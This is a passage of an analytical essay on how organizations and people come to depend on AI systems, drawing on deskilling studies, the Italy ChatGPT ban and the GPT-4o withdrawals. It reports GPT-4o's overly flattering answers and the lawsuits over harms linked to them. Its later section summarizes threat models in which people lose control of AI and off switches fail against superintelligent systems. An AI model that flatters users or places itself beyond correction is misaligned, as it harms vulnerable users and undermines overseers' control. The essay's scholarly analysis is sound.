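### What carries over if the AI has no mind

If AI systems are not conscious and want no recognition, material dependence still carries over almost unchanged, because a master who relies on a cook would go just as hungry without one whatever the cook's inner life. But Hegel's master commands his servant directly, while a benefits office that relies on a company's AI system lacks that control, since the company can change or withdraw the system whenever its contract allows. Hegel's story has no third party like the company, so it cannot show who gains when the master grows dependent.

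The problem of failed recognition mostly does not apply to organizations, which, like Fanon's master, want only the work. It may still apply to people who turn to a chatbot for approval. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots adapt to what users type but do not reconsider their own norms, which a genuine partner in discussion would have to do. Their praise resembles that of a servant who dares not disagree. People with friends and colleagues lose little by this because they can get recognition elsewhere, as masters can from one another. The danger is greatest for people whose chatbot has replaced other company.

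People can also give recognition to a machine that gives none back. Nolen Gertz's *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* (2016) discusses soldiers who name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives for them. Gertz later explained this by solidarity: the robot does a soldier's job, so soldiers see themselves in it. Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"*, doubts this, because a cash machine does a bank clerk's job and nobody would risk their life for one. She thinks people respond to the robot's vulnerability and its resistance to destruction. On either account, the bond arises whether or not the robot has any experiences. The bond could also make a system harder to give up, which in Emerson's terms is a rise in motivational investment.

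Juchniewicz also discusses the people whom a system classifies. She reports Rosalie Waelen's argument that facial recognition software can harm people's self-development by failing to register them properly, whatever the software itself is. An applicant whom the benefits system rejects without a caseworker reading the file may feel similarly slighted. Unlike Hegel's master, who is disappointed by the recognition he gets from his own servant, the applicant gets no recognition from a system that serves someone else.

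The servant's half of Hegel's account of formation through work does not carry over to AI. Developers train AI systems on tasks, and the systems get better at them, but Hegel's servant comes to know himself as free by seeing his own purpose in a finished object. Hegel also thought this required the fear of death. *What Hegel Has to Teach Us About AI* (Blog of the APA, 2023) argues that his account of how mind relates to life sets a standard for any supposed artificial intelligence. A system that is not alive would obviously fall short on the fear of death. Hegel called skill without that fear cleverness within a certain range, which is a fair description of software that decides benefit claims.

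The half of Hegel's story about the master assumes nothing about the servant's mind. If people develop by working on things that resist them, someone who hands over all such work misses that development, whether the work goes to a person or a program. Hegel says that the master fails to develop, not that he forgets what he once knew. Both can happen in an office. The retired caseworkers may be forgetting how to judge a claim, while the six remaining staff never learned. Experiments are needed to find out whether using AI weakens people's skills, since a philosophical story from 1807 cannot settle that.

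### What would change if the AI were conscious

A conscious system might want recognition and be able to give it, but that alone would not make its recognition worth having. Hegel's servant is conscious too, and his recognition fails to satisfy the master because he cannot refuse to give it. If a developer had trained a conscious system to agree with its users, its praise would still be one-sided. The praise would be worth more if the system could withhold it without penalty, but a user who allowed that would give up part of the control that makes someone a master.

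If a system cared about its own survival and recognized its work as its own, it would meet Hegel's conditions much more closely than present software appears to, and formation through work would become a real possibility. Even then, the servant in the *Phenomenology* gains a sense of self. Control over the master would take further steps, which Hegel does not supply.

The moral position would change most. Saunders appeals to Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as means, and thinks domination is wrong because it fails to respect others as rational agents. If an AI system were such an agent, owning it could be wrong even if its owners were content and could do without it. The office's material dependence would not change, because the office would still have the same applications to decide and the same poor alternatives.

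### Hegel compared with Emerson

Emerson and Hegel differ over where power starts. In the *Phenomenology*, it starts with a threat of death, the kind of power that fits Emerson's theory least well. An earlier manuscript of Hegel's, from 1802–03, is closer to Emerson's theory. In the part that Blunden reproduces, the master owns a surplus of what people physically need and the servant lacks it, so the servant depends on the master, and this dependence gives the master power.

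Emerson's equations also explain why the master still rules even though he depends on the servant. Each has power over the other, but the servant has more to lose because he fears for his life.

Emerson measures the size of an advantage at a given moment. In the invented figures for the benefits office, its dependence on the company roughly tripled in five years, but this kind of calculation takes the alternatives as given and does not explain the rise. In Emerson's own example of a shift in power, a third child moves into the neighbourhood, so the change comes from outside the relation. Hegel's story points to a change from within. While the system decided the cases, nobody at the office was learning to decide them, so going back to caseworkers became more expensive every year without the supplier having to do anything beyond providing the system.

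The two accounts also lead to different predictions about dependence on AI. Emerson expected the weaker party to look for relief, so on his account dependence should tend to level off as users react to it. On a Hegelian view, the party that has handed over the work becomes steadily worse at finding relief, because building an alternative, or even judging whether a rival product is any good, takes experience it no longer gets. Dependence should then keep growing for as long as the service works well, and users may notice only when they try to leave.

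## How using AI removes the alternatives to it

As the benefits office used the AI system over five years, the cost of going back to caseworkers rose to $4 million. In Emerson's terms, using the system made the alternative less available.

Using AI can remove the alternatives to it in several ways. Staff forget how to do the work, or new staff never learn it. The organization gives up the posts, training and records that the old method needed. The workload grows until only the AI system can handle it. Competitors adopt AI too, and prices fall below what the old method costs.

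### Bainbridge's operators

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how operators of automated industrial plants lose their skills. They stay on to watch the system and take over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. An experienced operator can move the plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. But these skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator can become an inexperienced one after years of monitoring.

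Yet the operator takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that the operator may have to step in at short notice, without knowing what led up to the failure, and may never have run the process by hand. The six remaining staff at the benefits office are in that last position.

Later research on pilots only partly supports Bainbridge. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and others in which cockpit automation left manual flying skills largely intact, but pilots became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. This offers little reassurance about office work, because judging a claim depends almost entirely on those kinds of abilities.

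### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Researchers do not all mean the same thing by deskilling. In *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, it is the decay of a skill that someone once had. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a broader measure, the skilling effect, which one can write as:

λt = quality of a person's unaided decisions at time t after repeated AI help − what that quality would have been at time t without any AI help

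A negative value means deskilling. By this measure, a trainee who improves every month is still deskilled if they would have improved faster without AI.

Both kinds of deskilling leave the organization with someone who can't replace the system, but they require different tests. Testing the same people before and after they use AI can detect decay. Estimating λt also requires testing similar people who did not use AI, since practice, fatigue or a change in the work could alter performance over the same period.

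### Doctors before and after AI

The most discussed evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the system was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

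The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

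AI may not have caused all of the decline in detection. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the study has no figures on how long they spent looking, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall. Most of the decline also came from the group's five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%.

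With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less vigilant and that the AI made up for only part of the loss. But a change in the patients or the working conditions could also explain the figure.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on what happens to clinicians' skills after they use AI. A Norwegian trial has since added some. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9%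 to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding such a polyp were practically the same in the last phase as in the first. The six experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%, so they did not improve with AI or clearly get worse afterwards.

For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher. That is consistent with a moderate loss of skill but not with one as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. When the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If so, the effect may be a lapse of attention that goes away once people know the system isn't coming back. However,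 the Norwegian study had no comparison group, and doctors who got no benefit from the system may never have relied on it much.

Whether the loss is temporary matters a lot for dependence. A hospital whose doctors recover within weeks still has its alternative, though it has to get through a few bad weeks. Zhou's own hospital in California tried a similar system for three months, saw no improvement in detection and did not keep it. It could drop the system because its doctors had been doing the whole procedure all along, with the system as an additional check. The caseworkers at the benefits office had no such continuing practice.

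### Learning with AI in the room

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work they would have learned from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 0.74 standard deviations, and was not significantly faster at the tasks on average. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when checking an AI system's work.

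These weren't beginners, since more than half had been coding for at least seven years. But results within the AI group varied enormously with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
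| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the differences between groups may partly reflect the people in them. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later.

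*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments on shorter tasks. In the first, people who had used AI for twelve fraction problems solved 57% of the next three without it, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and using AI let weak participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, they screened everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant.

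The difference in scores probably reflects practice, since fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. The comparison group had just practised on eleven problems, and many in the AI group had not. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers later scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an experiment with logic puzzles, where people who used AI in place of their own reasoning improved less.

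*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the best source on long-term effects. It covers 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one Chinese county and compares changes in pupils' marks after they started using AI with changes among pupils who never used it. Six months after they started, AI users' homework scores were up by 18% and their average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in closed-book monthly exams were down by 20%. College entrance-exam scores fell by 18% and high-school entrance-exam scores by 24%. The full loss took about two years to appear, so hour-long experiments may miss most of it.

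These estimates are large enough to warrant some suspicion. Pupils chose when to start using AI and reported the date in a survey. The method assumes that without AI, users' marks would have changed as much as non-users' did. But a pupil who was losing interest in school might well have started copying homework from a chatbot, and done worse in exams even without it.

In the same study, pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. The loss after five months of use also shrank, from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers were adapting. Strömberg and colleagues cite a Harvard physics course in which students learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor built for teaching than from an active-learning class. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), an experiment by Bastani and others in high-school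 mathematics found that unrestricted AI harmed later unaided work, but a tutor offering structured help largely avoided this. So AI can leave people more skilled, although the pupils in the Chinese county mostly didn't use it that way when left to themselves.

### What calculators did and did not take away

People have long had similar worries about tools, and many proved wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' calculating and problem-solving skills. They also cite a review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That finding is less relevant here because healthier people may simply use more technology, and because the studies measured general cognitive health, not the ability to do a particular job.

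The evidence on calculators is a fair reason to expect less damage from AI than critics fear. Margondai and colleagues suggest that AI might be different because a calculator does only the pupil's arithmetic, whereas a chatbot can do the reasoning too. They regard this as a hypothesis with early and limited support, which seems right.

A loss of skill gives another party leverage only if that party can withhold the replacement or make it more expensive. Calculators would have given nobody much power even if they had ruined everyone's long division, because they are cheap, last for years, come from many manufacturers and keep working whatever their makers decide.

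### Posts, training and records

An organization can lose its alternative to AI even if no employee forgets anything, because employees leave. The forty caseworkers at the benefits office took their knowledge with them when they retired or changed jobs. Layoffs on that scale seem uncommon so far, but cutting the work that beginners learn from is less visible and may matter more.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that when AI generates the ideas, simulates the customers and drafts the messages for product development teams, junior staff no longer do the tasks through which their seniors acquired judgment. They become skilled at using AI output but can't tell when it is wrong, and this stays hidden until a new kind of problem comes up. The paper has no measurements to support this argument, but it fits what Shen and Tamkin found about debugging. *AI as Teammate* regards the decay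 of an existing skill as easier to spot than the absence of one never learned, since a person who used to pass an assessment now does worse, but this assumes that someone still assesses people without AI.

Training also happens outside the organization. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, reports that enrolment in four-year computer science programmes in the United States fell by 8.1% in the 2025–26 academic year, the steepest fall of any field. The co-founder of one education business blamed its closure on AI's effect on entry-level coding jobs. Neither proves much about AI, since students also respond to hiring slumps that have other causes, and the same review notes that another education company, 2U, went bankrupt under debts from an acquisition.

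The loss of useful training records is easy to overlook. When caseworkers decided applications, their files showed how they had handled odd cases, and new recruits could learn from them. After five years, nearly all the recent files contain the system's decisions. If the office wanted to train caseworkers again, it would have to use old cases decided under old rules, or the output of the system they were supposed to replace. *Innovating with Generative AI* describes a related problem in which product teams test AI-generated ideas on AI-simulated customers and can drift away from what real customers want, with no outside signal to correct them.

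### Work that only the system can keep up with

Suppose the forty caseworkers used to decide 24,000 applications a year, or 600 each. The system decides them in minutes, so the city starts checking every tenant's eligibility four times a year instead of once. The office now makes 96,000 decisions a year, which would take 160 caseworkers at the old pace. Going back to human decisions would therefore cost four times as much as before, even if all forty of the original staff were available and had kept their skills. The city could return to annual checks, but landlords, tenants and the budget may all have adjusted to quarterly ones by then.

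Deadlines can also remove the option of working without AI. Participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Everyone with AI finished both, but four of the 26 without it did not, although the groups' average times were similar. If an employer set the deadline by what the AI group managed, some competent programmers could no longer meet it unaided.

Redesign also changes which tasks people practise. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a position paper on freelancers, argues that clients increasingly want them to check AI output instead of producing work themselves. Freelancers are affected early and have no employer to mentor or retrain them. Checking can be skilled work, but it does not maintain the ability to produce the work from scratch, which clients would need if the AI became unavailable.

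### When competitors adopt it too

Competition can make the old method unaffordable even if everyone keeps the skill to use it. Suppose several firms translate technical manuals. A job done by hand costs $100 and sells for $110. With AI it costs $60, including the supplier's fee. The first firm to adopt AI earns $50 a job instead of $10, and it could go back to the old method and still make a profit. Once the other firms adopt AI too, competition pushes the price down to $70. Every firm is back to earning $10 a job, and a firm that returned to translating by hand would lose $30 on each one.

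Suppose also that there is only one AI supplier. If it demanded another $20 a job from just one firm, that firm would do better to close. If it demanded $20 more from every firm, they could pass the increase on to their customers, and translating by hand would still cost more. The supplier could raise its fee by up to $40 before translating by hand became as cheap. Most of the dependence is therefore shared by the industry and its customers, and it wouldn't show up in a single firm's accounts.

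*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts overdependence that weakens human abilities among the risks that can arise without any AI system behaving badly, and lists competitive pressure among the factors that make all AI risks worse. The two can combine, as with the translators, when each firm makes a sensible decision and the firms together remove an option they all once had.

It is hard to say how far this has gone. Most American businesses still don't use AI, so in most industries a firm without it competes mainly with others like itself. The pressure to use AI is presumably much greater in computing and publishing, where most firms already do. A public office has no such competitors, but a city council may well ask why its office spends more per application than the next city's.

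Similarly, the Chinese pupils who did their homework unaided spent longer on it and got lower marks than classmates who used AI, and only the closed-book exam showed who had learned more. Few workplaces have anything like a closed-book exam, so an employee who keeps up a skill by working without AI may just look slow.

### One person's loss and everyone's

Most people can't repair a boiler, but this does them little harm because they can call any of several heating engineers. Similarly, a caseworker who forgets how to judge a claim has lost a skill, but the office can hire someone else who has it. The office loses its human alternative to AI only when nobody is left who can do the work or teach it. Almost all of the experimental evidence is about individuals, so it shows how such a loss could begin, but not that one is under way.

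In the Chinese data, about 80% of pupils used AI by June 2025, and 81% of those users finished homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they were probably having AI do it. They make up roughly two thirds of all pupils, and the remaining third either did not use AI or apparently still did the work themselves. A society can get by with a third of its people able to do something, and it needs far fewer for most specialized skills.

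Selection can also protect a skilled group. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming-contest site that doesn't stop people using AI, and linked them to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban it and supervise contestants in person. The patterns were consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside their own practice and excluding those who used it instead of practising. As long as somebody runs tests like these and rewards the people who pass, some people will have a reason to keep learning. But elite programmers are an easy case because many of them enjoy the practice, whereas probably nobody would learn to assess rent applications by hand for enjoyment.

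The danger is greater for skills that people acquire only on the job. The Polish doctors trained decades before AI reached their clinics, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Neither study includes doctors who have never worked without AI. If today's experts keep their skills, as the Norwegian results suggest they may, hospitals will have a human alternative until they retire. After that, hospitals will have one only if someone has trained their successors.

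The benefits office could put off this problem for years by hiring caseworkers from other cities. Its $4 million estimate for going back to caseworkers depends on there being caseworkers to hire. If every city buys a similar system and lets its caseworkers go, the estimate becomes useless, even though nothing at the office has changed. The office would then have to choose among AI suppliers, and it could refuse one supplier's demand only if another would take its business.

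## Why a system people depend on is hard to switch off

Poor alternatives can also make the benefits office put up with a bad system. Suppose the supplier demands nothing, but the system rejects some applicants who qualify for help with rent. The office is free to switch it off, but whether it does will depend largely on the withdrawal cost, which is what a user loses by giving up a system, including any losses from moving to the best substitute.

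An organization therefore tolerates a system's faults or unwanted behaviour until they do more harm than withdrawing the system would. This holds even if nobody threatens the organization and the system doesn't resist being turned off. Whether this protection from being switched off counts as the system's own power is a separate question.

### The same fault in year one and year five

In the invented figures used so far, the system is worth $1.5 million more to the office over three years than caseworkers are, so withdrawal costs that much plus the cost of going back to them. Now suppose that appeals and compensation for wrongly rejected applicants cost the office $0.8 million a year, or $2.4 million over three years, and that this never changes. Each row below looks three years ahead, in millions of dollars:

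| Year | Cost of going back to caseworkers | Withdrawal cost | Cost of the fault | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | Remove the system |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | Remove the system |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 | Keep it |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.4 | Keep it |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 | Keep it |

By year five, the rival product has become a slightly cheaper replacement than caseworkers, so withdrawing the system costs $5.0 million instead of $5.5 million. This assumes that the rival doesn't have the same fault. If it does, only the caseworkers would solve the problem.

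By year five, everyone knows about the fault, but nobody proposes removing the system. The office is applying the same standard as in year one, although a visiting inspector might conclude that the staff had become careless. Removing the system in year two would have saved only $0.3 million, so a busy manager could easily have put it off, and a year later removal would no longer have saved money. Many faults are also discovered late. If the office discovered this one in year three, it never had a chance to remove the system while that was the cheaper choice.

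The cost of withdrawal also affects whether the supplier makes repairs. Losing the office would cost the supplier $0.8 million, so in year one it has good reason to make a repair that costs $0.5 million. In year five, it can expect to keep the contract whether or not it makes the repair.

The rule counts only costs that fall on whoever makes the decision. If the rejected applicants lose another $4 million in rent support, the fault does $6.4 million of harm in total, more than the $5.0 million that withdrawal would cost the office. The office still has no financial reason to act, because its own share is $2.4 million. (Withdrawal would hurt applicants as well, through delays, so the full comparison is closer than these figures suggest.)

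### Dependence as the cost of leaving

Measuring dependence by how much someone would lose by leaving is an old idea. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, found it in writers from Machiavelli to Adam Smith, and complained that his fellow political scientists kept reinventing it. He distinguished two ordinary meanings of "dependence", being affected by something and standing to lose a lot by doing without it. He thought only the second, which is close to Emerson's, was worth calling dependence.

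A relation can be unpleasant and still involve dependence in this sense. Baldwin's example is an arms race, which either side could end at any time, but both continue because they expect the alternative to be worse. Similarly, the office in year five may dislike the system and still lose by giving it up.

Baldwin took much of this from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a country's gain from trade is the same as the loss it would suffer if trade stopped. Applied to AI, this would mean that the cost of withdrawing a system equals the productivity gain from using it, but only if stopping puts the user back where it started. The two were nearly equal for the office in year one, when the system was worth $1.5 million more than caseworkers and withdrawal cost $1.6 million. By year five the gain over caseworkers was still $1.5 million, but withdrawal cost $5.0 million, because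 the office's alternatives had decayed while it used the system.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye separated sensitivity, the disruption a change causes before people adjust to it, from vulnerability, the loss that remains after they have adjusted. Baldwin described sensitivity more loosely, as the effects two parties have on each other, and wanted to stop calling it a kind of dependence. He had good reason to, since trade can be highly sensitive to small price changes precisely because buyers can easily switch, as the economist Richard Cooper had pointed out. For example, a translator with three interchangeable chatbots may drop one the day its price rises, and this strong reaction is a sign of low dependence.

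Withdrawing a system may therefore cause a week of chaos even when the people who depend on it are not very vulnerable, or cause little disruption but leave a permanent loss. Past withdrawals give some idea of both outcomes.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned on 28 April, after its maker, OpenAI, addressed the concerns. Economists could use public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries who had kept their access.

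*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. But it measured output as the chance that a developer published a new release of a program on a given day, which was only about 2.4% to begin with. The drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organization on their profile, and broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

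A year later, the same economists replaced that draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and four working days on either side of the ban. It found no significant overall effect on output. Experienced users resolved fewer reported problems during the ban. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and beginners had trouble noticing the errors.

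In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including the whole ban and the four weeks after it. Italian output was 6.4% lower during the ban than it would otherwise have been, then returned to normal. Most of the loss came from the newest quarter of users, whose output fell 15.2%, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Bonabi and colleagues say the newcomers had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned, although by then their output was not significantly different from before the ban.

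The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky classed roughly half their sample as less experienced and checked whether each person did anything on a given day. Bonabi and colleagues measured how much people did over a month. A beginner might manage for a few days without ChatGPT, or even do better without its bad advice, and still fall behind over four weeks.

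For most developers, the loss was small and brief. The weekly figures don't clearly show that they adjusted while the ban lasted. Compared with the week before the ban, output was about 8% lower in the first week, 3% and 1% lower in the next two, and 7% lower in the fourth. These figures are noisy, but the gap should have kept shrinking if developers were steadily adjusting. Some people also got round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Italian searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, so a complete loss of access might have reduced output more.

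ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and nearly all of these developers had learned to program without it. They were in a similar position to the benefits office in year one. The result is good evidence that withdrawing a system early can cause little disruption, but it is little help in estimating how much disruption a similar ban would cause now.

The loss people expect can matter as much as the actual loss. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite Italian developers who called ChatGPT an essential part of their daily routine and warned that the ban threatened the country's competitiveness. The measured loss was much smaller than those warnings implied. An organization decides whether to switch off a system based on the loss it expects, so an exaggerated fear of disruption can keep a faulty system running just as well as a justified fear can. The Italian authority could act despite such warnings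 partly because it was enforcing privacy law and was not losing any output itself.

### What an outage measures

On 20 October 2025, a software fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for about fifteen hours. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity all had trouble. Dependence on Amazon's cloud looked enormous, judging by that day alone.

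But an outage of this length measures only sensitivity. Amazon fixed the fault before most customers could have moved to another provider, so nobody learned what those customers would have lost after moving. A short outage can also make dependence look smaller than it is. If the benefits system went down for a day, staff could leave the applications until the next morning and lose little, but if it never came back, the office would have nobody able to decide them. The office would learn more from the outage if its six remaining staff spent the day trying to decide some cases by hand.

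### The two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is the closest real case of an AI system staying in service because users depended on it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

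The protesters depended on GPT-4o in different ways. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days that August. About 13% described dependence in their work, such as a creative business built around the model, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts and 38% of 76 English ones from the first two days. A more capable replacement does little for attached users, because they want the original model. Both samples include only people upset enough to post, so they cannot show how common either kind of dependence was among all users.

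OpenAI could remove GPT-4o, but the model's users bore most of the loss. Their protest shifted some of that loss to the company, which risked losing subscribers. As a result, a model with a known fault stayed available for another six months. In April 2025 OpenAI had already withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. The OECD incident database summary *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises.

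Users resisted smaller corrections too. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. About 8% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about such interventions, which users often said had made the model worse.

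OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Wu found that posting peaked around that date, above its August level, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. This fits the tolerance rule. By OpenAI's account, it had used the earlier complaints to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and to let users adjust their warmth, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Because the alternatives had improved since August, withdrawal had become easier for most users and for the company. The fault may also have become a bigger problem. According to the OECD summary, the lawsuits prompted the retirement, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention them.

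The 0.1% figure needs some care because most people could not have chosen the model, which OpenAI had brought back only for paying users (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). Even this tiny share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people, about 100,000 by Fortune's (2026) estimate.

The loss in August lasted about a day for paying users. The loss in February was permanent, but most users had already moved on and probably noticed little. Those attached to the model may have felt a lasting loss. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Software developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface, but Wu reports that four days later OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT, leaving an older one. Posting declined gradually after February, which could mean that people had recovered or given up.

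Naito argues that attachment makes a model harder to withdraw and so shortens the time a company has to make safety changes. The August reversal fits that argument. The February retirement suggests that a company can get another chance to make those changes if the substitutes improve, at least while the attached users are a small minority.

### From Bill Joy to 2026

The worry that people might become too dependent on machines to turn them off is much older than chatbots. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy quoted a passage about it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired*. He had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and was disturbed to learn that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with mail bombs.

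In the passage's scenario, people let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. The machines don't seize power, and people don't deliberately hand it over. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running become too complicated for people to make, and people can't turn the machines off because doing so "would amount to suicide". Under the tolerance rule, the withdrawal cost is then so high that no fault could exceed it.

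Later writing on AI safety often doubted off switches for a different reason. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, reports general agreement that measures such as shut-off mechanisms would at best work temporarily on a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. By Kaczynski's argument, even a mediocre program that never resisted being switched off could be just as hard to remove if nobody could do its work.

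*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the erosion of control as a separate route to losing control of AI, distinct from AI agents that escape or rapidly improve their successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the argument into steps. People first transfer important decisions to AI, then become less able to influence events, and finally lose any realistic way of regaining that influence. Only the last step makes the loss permanent, and each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not show that people have lost control, because they may keep the right to decide, ways to replace the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement.

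This claim is more careful than Kaczynski's, whose weakest point is the assumption that nobody would maintain an alternative while the machines took over. If an organization keeps a fallback and regularly tests it, the withdrawal cost need not rise as it did at the benefits office. Suppose the office had kept a few caseworkers deciding real applications, and so held the cost of going back to $0.5 million. Withdrawal in year five would then cost $2.0 million, less than the $2.4 million fault, so the office would still do better to remove the system. Testing matters because an untried plan may depend on skills the staff no longer have.

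The fallback would help even if the system worked perfectly. If the supplier raised its fee, the fallback would reduce the largest increase worth paying over three years from $5.0 million to $2.0 million. An office that considered only the $0.4 million saved by removing the faulty system might decide that the fallback wasn't worth its wages.

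## AI that handles an organization's uncertainty

The benefits office depends on an outside company, but departments and work groups within an organization also depend on one another. A group that others depend on can gain power over them without any formal authority. The classic example is the mechanics in French tobacco factories.

### The mechanics of the tobacco factories

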